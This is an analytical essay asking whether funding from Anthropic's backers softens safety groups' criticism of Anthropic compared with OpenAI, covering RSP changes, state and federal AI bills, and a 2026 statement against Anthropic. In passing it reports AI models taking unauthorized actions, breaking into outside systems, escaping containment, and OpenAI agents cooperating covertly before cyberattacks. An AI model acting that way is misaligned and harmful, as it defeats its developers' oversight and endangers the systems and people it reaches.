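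Some of the toughest criticism of Anthropic came from Joe Benton, who left its safety team in late August to join METR, a grantee. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He added that the problem was not about one particular company.

OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, but later disclosed that it had paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests.

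### The responses side by side

The table covers the responses described above. A dash means that the date is unavailable or that the quoted remarks contain no demand.

| Event | Who responded | Tie to Anthropic's backers | How soon | In what terms | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff agreements (2024) | AI company employees | Individuals | Weeks | The agreements stop staff from warning the public | All developers should stop enforcing them |
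| Anthropic's staff agreements (2024) | Habryka | Runs a Tallinn grantee | – | Anthropic used similar agreements | – |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Stein-Perlman | Individual | Days | "Clearly better" but "totally inadequate" | – |
| Anthropic's RSP (February 2026) | Painter, for METR | Tallinn grantee | Same day | "Triage mode" | – |
| | Center for AI Safety | Tallinn grantee, past Open Philanthropy grantee | 9 to 28 days | Weaker commitments as profits beckon | – |
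| | Williams and Freund | Unclear | Three weeks at most | Negative, then more positive | More binding commitments and more support for regulation |
| | Yudkowsky, personally | Co-founded a Tallinn grantee | Five weeks at most | The policy was empty | – |
| | Khlaaf, for AI Now | Unclear, possibly unlinked | – | "Veneer of safety" | – |
| | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it | About five months | Weakened pause commitment | Reverse the change |
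| OpenAI's break-ins (July 2026) | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Unclear | Under three weeks | "Warning shot" | Government action |
| Both companies' break-ins (July 2026) | Center for AI Safety | Tallinn grantee, past Open Philanthropy grantee | Under three weeks | Models are hard to contain | Slow AI development |
| Anthropic's break-ins (July 2026) | Benton | Individual, joining METR | Six weeks | "Partly a matter of luck" | Industry should put safety first |

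The RSP change offers the best test because grantees and a possibly unlinked group both responded to it. The grantees criticized Anthropic in public, so the money didn't silence them. The evidence fits better with the weaker accusation that the money softened their criticism. AI Now attacked Anthropic's motives most directly, METR used the mildest language, and neither CAIS nor METR asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. But AI Now didn't ask for that either, and the Future of Life Institute did.

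The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published 12 issues of its *AI Safety Newsletter* between mid-June and late November 2026, which give a rough check on whether it reserves harsh headlines for OpenAI. The main headline reported something unwelcome about Anthropic in three issues and about OpenAI in two, with one issue counted in both totals. The last of the three Anthropic issues followed CAIS's own statement against Anthropic on the eve of the stock market listing.

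The same archive also shows how a single event inflates a count. The Hugging Face attack appeared in the headlines or subheadings of three issues in a row, while Anthropic's break-ins reached the headlines once. The second of the three issues, the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported new details about the agents, and the third covered two technical reports. The center kept covering OpenAI because new facts about the company kept coming out.

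### Critics who speak for themselves

Some of the longest attacks on Anthropic come from individuals. Counting these attacks as criticism by grantees or by unlinked groups requires first finding out who pays for the writers' work.

Mikhail Samin published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* on 29 November 2025, three months before the RSP change. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had gone back on commitments and worked to weaken laws. He also rejected McCandlish's explanation that the wording of the staff agreements had been unclear, saying former employees had told him the secrecy terms were explicit. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought that publishing so early gave Samin very good standing to say "I told you so". Samin's essay shows that people in this community can attack Anthropic at length, but it is little evidence about grantees unless his own funding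 turns out to include lab-linked money.

Another early critic, a freelance journalist, published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* in May 2025, accusing the company of abandoning one of its first promises just as it released a new model. The journalist also wrote that Anthropic had "mostly managed to avoid scandals", while OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days and released an update that made ChatGPT agree with almost anything users told it. So even this critic of Anthropic thought OpenAI had done more to deserve criticism that spring.

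Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, has criticized both companies harshly. He wrote that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises" people had relied on, and that its commitments should from then on be read as statements of intent. He also gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it needed to use it. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period and suffered real harm by doing so. The release pause of November 2026 may meet that condition.

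Mowshowitz was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic over the break-ins. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, he described "a total failure of alignment training", meaning the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. He also faulted OpenAI for ignoring repeated warnings and leaving the model without meaningful supervision for a week. The harsher tone fits the facts of the two cases, so it isn't much evidence of favoritism.

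Commenters on Karnofsky's post made complaints that rarely appear in groups' official statements. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

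A third commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the decision without mentioning that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to become very rich. The complaint is fair, because the community has a strong norm of answering arguments without questioning motives, which could protect Anthropic even among people who have never applied for a grant.

### Campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring

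The largest campaign by safety groups against any AI company opposed an OpenAI plan that had no real equivalent at Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later moved its business into a company that the charity controlled. The plan, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, would have ended this control.

Encode, one of Tallinn's grantees, filed a brief supporting a lawsuit by Elon Musk and asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring plan. Former OpenAI employees filed their own brief. In April 2025, a group including former employees and Nobel laureates published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. OpenAI announced in May that the charity would keep control. In June, The Midas Project, a past Tallinn grantee, and another group published the "OpenAI Files", a large collection of documents and allegations about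 how OpenAI was run. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October.

Since its founding, Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. No charity was giving up control of it, so the attorneys general had no similar decision to make and Encode had no lawsuit to join. The nearest parallel is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board. Critics do question the trust; Mowshowitz, for example, wrote that he didn't see why he should put much stock in it. But any weakness in the trust would be ongoing, so campaigners have no deadline to organize around.

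Counting the restructuring campaign can change the result of a comparison. Take the invented example from earlier, in which grantees published 12 critiques of Anthropic and 28 of OpenAI, while unlinked groups published 10 and 20. Suppose 8 of the grantees' critiques of OpenAI were about the restructuring, but only 2 of the unlinked groups' were. Without them, the ratio of ratios becomes

(12 ÷ 20) ÷ (10 ÷ 18) = 1.08.

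The grantees looked slightly lenient towards Anthropic when the restructuring was included, with a ratio of 0.86, but slightly harder on Anthropic than the unlinked groups were when the restructuring was excluded.

Groups outside AI safety also campaigned over OpenAI, which is evidence against the suspicion that the grantees chose this campaign because OpenAI was a safe target. Public Citizen, an old consumer group with concerns far wider than AI, was asking California's attorney general to act on OpenAI's charitable status in January 2024, before most safety groups were involved. Dozens of California charities and community groups, which had their own reason to care because billions of dollars in charitable assets were at stake, later joined a separate campaign.

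The campaign could still have reduced scrutiny of Anthropic without anyone intending it. Encode and The Midas Project were small, and an employee who spends a year on OpenAI's charity has less time to read Anthropic's policies. OpenAI would have contributed to any such gap by subpoenaing both groups in the Musk case, which gave them a new grievance and more work.

Encode has since turned its attention to Anthropic as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an October 2026 reply from Dario Amodei to Nathan Calvin, one of Encode's senior staff, written while people were arguing over a draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic.

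### Journalism that donors pay for

Journalists pose a different problem from advocates. A safety group can openly campaign against one company, but a reporter is supposed to pursue stories regardless of which company they hurt, and readers usually can't see which stories the reporter didn't pursue.

In its article on the billions that Anthropic's employees plan to give away, Transformer disclosed that it relies on funding from Coefficient Giving. The conflict of interest was most obvious in that article. Transformer didn't repeat the disclosure in the text of another critical story about Anthropic, though the funding was just as relevant there.

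That story, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, concerned the $20 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Most of the press had assumed that the money would help elect sympathetic candidates, and the article listed Transformer among the outlets that had made this mistake. Transformer found that Anthropic had barred the money's use in federal elections. Anthropic hadn't told the public about the restriction, and revealed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law.

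A publication trying to protect Anthropic wouldn't have pursued this story. The article made the company look less generous and less candid, and suggested that its political ally might be "a paper tiger". But the criticism also reflects a view that Transformer's funder probably shares, that supporters of AI regulation need more money. The story shows that Transformer is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but one that also embarrassed Coefficient Giving would be a harder test.

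Other coverage has been more favorable to Anthropic. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* contrasted OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-5.5 to the public with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, a model with similar hacking abilities. The contrast was accurate, and any reporter might have drawn it. It would take a count of Transformer's articles to establish whether it draws such contrasts more often when they favor Anthropic.

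Most complaints about the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and pays for reporters at other news organizations, are not about favoritism toward Anthropic. The Washington Examiner objected that wealthy donors were paying for coverage of their "pet issue", the danger of AI. If that is right, Tarbell's reporters write too much about AI risk, which could hurt Anthropic as easily as OpenAI. Bass connects the center to Moskovitz's shares, but a funding link doesn't show how the money affected coverage.

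Tarbell's model allows a better test because its fellows cover the same events, under the same editors, as colleagues paid by the news organization itself. If donor money protects Anthropic, the company should be the subject of a smaller share of the fellows' critical stories than of their colleagues'.

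## Comparing positions on bills when Anthropic disagreed

Positions on bills are easier to compare than articles or posts because every company and group responds to the same text, usually in public and on a known date. When Anthropic objects to a bill, a grantee that wants it passed has to disagree with the company publicly or keep quiet. If grantees fear offending Anthropic's backers, they should support fewer of the bills Anthropic dislikes than groups with the same views but no ties to those backers.

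Companies can do more than support or oppose a bill. A company may try to weaken a bill rather than defeat it, and be willing to see it pass without the parts it dislikes. It can also support a bill late, after legislators have made the changes it wanted or the outcome is clear, when support requires little sacrifice. A company that weakens a bill and then endorses it can truthfully say that it supported regulation.

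A grantee that accepts an amendment Anthropic asked for may be deferring to Anthropic, or it may just want a bill that can pass.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. Early versions would have created a state regulator and let the attorney general sue a company over poor precautions before anyone had been hurt.

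The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS, co-sponsored the bill with Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Tallinn has given grants to the first two groups. In California, sponsors help write a bill and campaign for it.

Anthropic wanted to remove much of what the bill's supporters were asking for. *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (Gold, 2024) reported the company's first public position on 25 July. Anthropic urged legislators to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than prescribing precautions in advance. Critics said this would gut the regulator and prevent enforcement until it was too late.

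Anthropic registered a position of "Support If Amended" on the bill with the legislature, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a companion to Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. OpenAI opposed the bill, Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed the bill.

In August Wiener removed the new regulator from the bill and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this". THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated the letter as support. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* counts Anthropic as neutral, and argues that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing might reasonably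 prefer to wait for a better one. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Both grantees sponsored a bill that Anthropic wouldn't support as written, which is hard to reconcile with deference. They kept backing it after Wiener weakened it, but so did their co-sponsor, whose main concern isn't AI safety. The grantees also had a practical reason to be polite about Anthropic that August, because they needed Newsom's signature and Amodei's letter was one of the few favorable statements from a large AI company. If they held back criticism, the campaign for the bill explains it at least as well as Tallinn's money does.

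They also had good reason to be harder on OpenAI, which opposed the bill even after the changes.

### SB 53 as a control

A year later, Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that became law. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* says the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. It includes fines but doesn't create a regulator that can approve or reject a model.

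Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Jack Clark said that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard but that SB 53 "creates a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored". OpenAI opposed the bill. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 urging him not to adopt rules that might drive startups out of California, though the letter didn't name SB 53, according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

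Encode co-sponsored SB 53 too, so it was on Anthropic's side and against OpenAI. It had wanted this kind of law before Anthropic endorsed it, so someone counting friendly and unfriendly statements would be wrong to treat this as favoritism.

Such agreement is only weak evidence of deference, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an independent safety group would back a bill like SB 53 nine times in ten, and a group that always defers to Anthropic would back it every time. Seeing a group back the bill multiplies the odds that it is deferential by only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). But if Anthropic proposed a bill that an independent group would attack nine times in ten and a deferential group only once in ten, seeing a group attack it would divide those odds by nine.

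In 2025 Anthropic also sided with safety groups against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was lobbying Congress to vote against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The lobbying angered White House staff. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws that year.

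In Massachusetts, Anthropic again agreed with safety groups. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and the safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project supported a state AI safety bill, while OpenAI objected to its wording and recommended a requirement like one in Illinois. A grantee that campaigns for state AI laws will often side with Anthropic against OpenAI, regardless of who funds it.

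### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Encode worked on the bill, as it had on SB 1047.

Clark said publicly that Anthropic had given feedback on RAISE and still had concerns. He called the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions" and said the state might penalize a company for a deficient safety plan without first giving it a chance to fix the plan. One forum critic accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill and told people working on AI capabilities there to stop.

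Trade groups representing Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon opposed RAISE. OpenAI's own position while the legislature was considering the bill is unclear, so RAISE is useful for comparing Encode with Anthropic but not for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. WIRED later wrote that Anthropic had supported both the California and New York laws. That fairly describes Anthropic's final position but omits its earlier objections to RAISE. In the same article, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems and that the company wanted states to go further.

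RAISE is weaker evidence about grantees than SB 1047. Encode supported the bill while Anthropic was criticizing it, which is some evidence that it wasn't deferring to Anthropic. But Clark had listed objections without asking the governor to veto the bill, so Encode could support it without getting into a fight with Anthropic.

### The federal draft of October 2026

Encode's disagreement with Anthropic became much more direct in October 2026. In June, Anthropic had published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law, and told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The draft included preemption of state law.

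According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Those subjects make up most of SB 53 and much of RAISE. In return, the bill would create federal versions of these rules, provide for independent evaluators and give the government a way to stop a dangerous model.

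CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how a model could be suspended under the bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each company and its models. The companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

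The danger would have to be imminent, foreseeable and able to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also need to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs had recently disclosed came close to that much damage.

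#### Nathan Calvin's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who wrote that reading the bill had made him "viscerally angry". Calvin granted that the draft had some sensible parts, but thought that passing it would leave people less protected from catastrophes than existing law does.

He had two main objections, and he found the combination especially infuriating. First, the draft would take away powers that state courts already have. One provision appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development, release or internal use, even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then enforce such a suspension.

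Second, the federal government would have to meet what he called "an absurdly high bar". Officials would need to show an imminent catastrophe and explain in detail why no alternative would prevent it, and the court would give their judgment no special weight. The draft required the court to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but didn't mention the harm from leaving the model running.

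Nate Soares of MIRI, another Tallinn grantee, made the same point, writing that the law would make it "even harder than it already is for a court to block" an AI that threatens everyone.

Other critics compared the draft with Anthropic's earlier proposals. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, quoted the June framework's condition that "Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime". He thought the draft did not meet this condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than state laws, for example on internal use of models and how quickly companies must report incidents.

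Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said no other leading lab had proposed as much. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, mainly because it gave the government less power to write detailed rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He said there might be a good reason to limit both powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, as CNA reports that the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026 and that the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

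Calvin said Bullock's analysis was right but nicer than his own. Bullock then added that the draft didn't require the government to license evaluators, and that evaluators might compete for business by offering the labs the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Mother Jones, a magazine outside the AI safety field, published *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which also called the threshold too high and complained that the draft ignored harms such as AI-powered fraud. Calvin's criticism was more severe than the article's argument that the bill would regulate too little, because Calvin thought the country would be safer without the bill.

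#### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a public statement that Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes. Cimino said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said preemption should be narrow, even "scalpel-like", and that the draft let states keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He argued that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws alone. Still, he promised to rewrite the section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

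He also said the bar for blocking a model can't be "so high that the power never gets used". He was open to discussing a lower bar but didn't promise one.

Cimino said that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law. California's SB 53 does use those figures, but to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government may step in. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He added that Anthropic had updated the draft since June to let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally and to require companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

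Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement but thought Cimino had missed the main problem. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face had made stronger laws possible, but Anthropic was still offering a compromise from the summer. He argued that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and debate it afterwards.

Calvin then widened his criticism, publishing a list of nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. They included its spending on faster AI research, the weakening of the RSP, the leaked bill, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a setup mistake. Anthropic later withdrew that statement.

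In a long, friendly reply, Amodei thanked Calvin for his investigative work and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. He countered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including arguing publicly in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the last three items on Calvin's list, which include the draft bill, "could have been handled better", but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

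#### What the dispute shows about grantees

In October 2026, about a month before Anthropic's stock market listing, Calvin said publicly that the company's bill would make people less safe. Encode had received a larger recommended grant from Tallinn's fund the year before, and Anthropic's employees were about to have billions of dollars to give away, but the prospect of that money did not keep Encode quiet.

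Encode had strong reasons of its own to object, though. The draft would have overridden much of the two state laws Encode had worked on, which were its main achievements. Many others also criticized the draft, which made it less risky for Calvin to do so. The evidence would be stronger if Encode had criticized an Anthropic proposal that most other people in AI safety liked.

Anthropic and Encode both opposed preemption in 2025. When Anthropic included preemption in its own draft in 2026, Encode kept its position. Anthropic can argue that it changed its tactics but not its principle, because it had always allowed for preemption by a strong enough federal law. But if Encode simply followed Anthropic, it would have accepted the company's judgment that this draft was strong enough.

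The dispute is weaker evidence about groups that rely on Coefficient Giving, because the grantees who spoke out most clearly, Calvin and Soares, work for groups that Tallinn funds. Redwood, which depends most heavily on Coefficient Giving, does technical research, so its silence about a draft bill would mean little.

### Checking the charge that Anthropic weakened state bills

The statement CAIS organized before Anthropic's listing accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). CAIS repeated the charge a few days later in *AISN #86*. According to Mint, CAIS also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

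Anthropic's own words support the California charge on SB 1047, because it asked for less enforcement before a catastrophe than the sponsors wanted. Defenders say it was trying to turn a strong bill that couldn't pass into a weaker one that could. That may have been its motive, but it would still have been weakening the bill. Amodei's final letter was mildly favorable, so the evidence doesn't support some critics' further claim that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047.

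SB 53 does little to support the charge. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Amodei says the company "argued for a stronger version of SB53 than was ultimately passed". A letter or proposed amendment from the time would be much more convincing evidence of this than his account a year later.

The New York accusation is plausible but less well supported. Clark's criticisms and his mention of feedback show that Anthropic wanted changes to RAISE, and the changes he suggested would have made the law easier on companies. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays the stronger accusation that Anthropic systematically sought to weaken or kill strong safety rules in both New York and California. Checking this for New York would require obtaining the amendments Anthropic sent to Albany and comparing them with the ones Hochul negotiated.

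Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favor data centers. These figures don't show what Anthropic asked for on SB 1047 or RAISE.

It is harder to judge whether the lobbying was "self-serving." SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, and Anthropic argued in its endorsement that without the law, competition could push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The law therefore protected Anthropic from less careful rivals while requiring it to change little. But other large developers had adopted similar safety frameworks, so they could also have supported SB 53 without changing much, and OpenAI still opposed it.

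CAIS's Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, and CAIS signed a harsh public accusation against Anthropic in 2026. The delay might suggest that CAIS had been holding back, or the leaked draft and the weaker RSP might have changed its view of what Anthropic had been doing all along.

### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

In early 2026, Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that Brad Carson leads, but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. A spokesperson told Transformer that the gift was for educating the public about AI policy and promoting responsible AI.

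The group can still use the money for advertisements about AI policy that mention politicians, as long as the ads don't tell people how to vote. In one campaign, Public First Action told New Jersey voters to call Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

The gift may also help with elections indirectly. Tax rules don't allow electing candidates to be the main activity of a nonprofit like this one, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Carson told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly $50 million, but didn't make clear whether that included its super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. If the nonprofit received all of it, it could spend up to about $25 million on elections. Without Anthropic's $20 million, the limit would be about $15 million. The gift would therefore raise the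 limit by $10 million, even though other donors would have to supply all the money spent on elections.

In the spring of 2026, the group was far below either ceiling. Its super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the nonprofit had passed them at least $5.5 million from donors it wouldn't name. Six people had given to the super PACs openly, including two Anthropic employees, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Anthropic's restriction doesn't apply to its employees' own money.

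OpenAI has a similar indirect tie to the other side through its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife are major donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who want lighter regulation, though OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

It is unclear whether Public First Action has ever opposed Anthropic on a bill. Agreement between them would be weak evidence that the funding influenced the group, because Anthropic presumably chose to fund a group that already shared its views on policy. The leaked draft is the best test of the group's independence, since the group campaigns for AI safeguards and the draft would have overridden some that states had already adopted. If Public First Action stayed silent or supported the draft while Encode attacked it, the $20 million would be an obvious possible reason.

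### Positions on the bills

The table includes the bills on which Anthropic agreed with the grantees, so that readers can separate them from the ones that test deference.

| Bill | Main point in dispute | Anthropic | OpenAI | Grantees | Can it test deference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Enforcement before a catastrophe | Sought to weaken it, then gave qualified approval | Opposed | CAIS Action Fund and Encode sponsored it | Yes |
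| Federal preemption measure (2025) | Blocking state AI laws | Opposed | Supported a moratorium on state laws | Encode opposed | No, they agreed |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Broad definitions, and penalties before a company can fix its plan | Criticized it, then supported it late | Unclear | Encode worked on it | Partly |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Required disclosure and incident reports | Endorsed before passage | Opposed | Encode sponsored it | No, they agreed |
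| Massachusetts safety bill | Wording of the AI safety rules | Supported | Objected | Encode supported | No, they agreed |
| Anthropic's federal draft (2026) | Preemption, and a high bar for blocking models | Proposed it, then promised changes | Unclear | Calvin of Encode and Soares of MIRI attacked it | Yes |

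## Weighing what grantees say about criticizing Anthropic

Encode's Nathan Calvin and MIRI's Nate Soares openly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, but that doesn't show what other people decided not to publish. Self-censorship means withholding criticism one believes to be correct, for fear of losing money, access or relationships. It leaves almost no public record, so most evidence of it has to come from people describing their own choices or what others told them in private.

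The sharpest claims about self-censorship came with a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long, with a short introduction. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". According to the introduction, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but the statement singles out Anthropic because no other developer presents itself as an AI safety company.

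In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports three charges against Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made in its announcement. CAIS says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while promoting it to investors as a core advantage. It also says that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The evidence for the lobbying charge is stronger in California than in New York.

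Anthropic's statements to investors support the charge about self-improvement well. Mint reports that its stock market filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told The National that Anthropic's leaders give warnings in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. The filing is public, so it isn't evidence of what they say in private, but it does show that Anthropic uses as a selling point something it also calls dangerous. Anthropic could believe both, if it thinks a careful company should be the first to build self-improving AI, but the signatories regard that belief as the problem.

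The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges in the RSP, but wrong that it did so "quietly". In February the company published the new policy with its reasons, and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length on a forum where critics could reply.

The statement is harsh but demands very little. It doesn't call on Anthropic to restore its old pledge, pause its research or withdraw a bill, which probably made it easier to sign. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, is on the same list as Soares, whose institute wants governments to halt the race. Both could object to "self-serving regulation", Verdon because Anthropic wants too much regulation and Soares because it wants too little. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement criticizes the company's position and isn't a technical test of its models.

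The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. A few days later, when the list had grown from about 90 names to more than 1,000, CAIS wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS. It therefore took more of the risk of offending Anthropic than the other signatories did.

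### The signatories' funding

About a fifth of the people on the early list lead or work for AI safety groups. The table sorts the main ones by what is known about their groups' funding from Anthropic's backers.

| Signatory | Group | Lab-linked money |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Tallinn's fund, $433,911, plus $772,000 to its Action Fund (2025); Open Philanthropy until an exit grant in 2023 |
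| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Tallinn's fund, up to $1,607,000 (2025) |
| Tyler Johnston | The Midas Project | Tallinn's fund, $31,000 (2024) |
| Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jason Van Beek | Future of Life Institute | None in the fund's 2024 and 2025 lists; Tallinn co-founded the institute |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | Coefficient Giving turned it down |
| Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy | ControlAI | Unclear |
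| Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | Center for AI Security (CeSIA) | Unclear |
| Mikhail Samin | AI Governance and Safety Institute | Unclear |

A group that isn't on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists may still take money from Tallinn, who has written that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's public page. He has also said that the Future of Life Institute follows a policy similar to his own of funding AI safety from AI investments. He didn't name the companies, but the institute may have relevant investments of its own.

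A person who signs a statement doesn't commit their employer to it, so Soares's signature doesn't establish MIRI's view of Anthropic any more than Steven Pinker's establishes Harvard's. CAIS, however, announced its support as an organization. The Future of Life Institute comes close to that, since its chair, president and head of government affairs all signed.

Still, leaders of three groups that Tallinn has funded put their names to one of the harshest public attacks on Anthropic. Soares may have had the most to lose, because the fund's 2025 recommendation for MIRI, though mostly a matching pledge, was larger than those for CAIS and The Midas Project combined.

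The early list has no one from Redwood Research or Transformer, the two groups with the clearest current funding from Coefficient Giving, which fits the suspicion that Moskovitz's money discourages criticism more than Tallinn's does. But Transformer is a news publication, and many journalists would refuse to sign a campaign statement about a company they cover. Redwood mostly does technical research and may rarely sign such statements.

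METR, SaferAI, Encode and the AI Now Institute are missing from the early list too, though people from these groups may have signed later. METR has staff inside Anthropic and tries to sound neutral about every company. SaferAI grades AI companies, which could be a reason to stay out of campaigns, although the Future of Life Institute also grades them and its leaders signed. AI Now may take no money linked to AI labs, and its chief AI scientist had already accused Anthropic of using safety as marketing.

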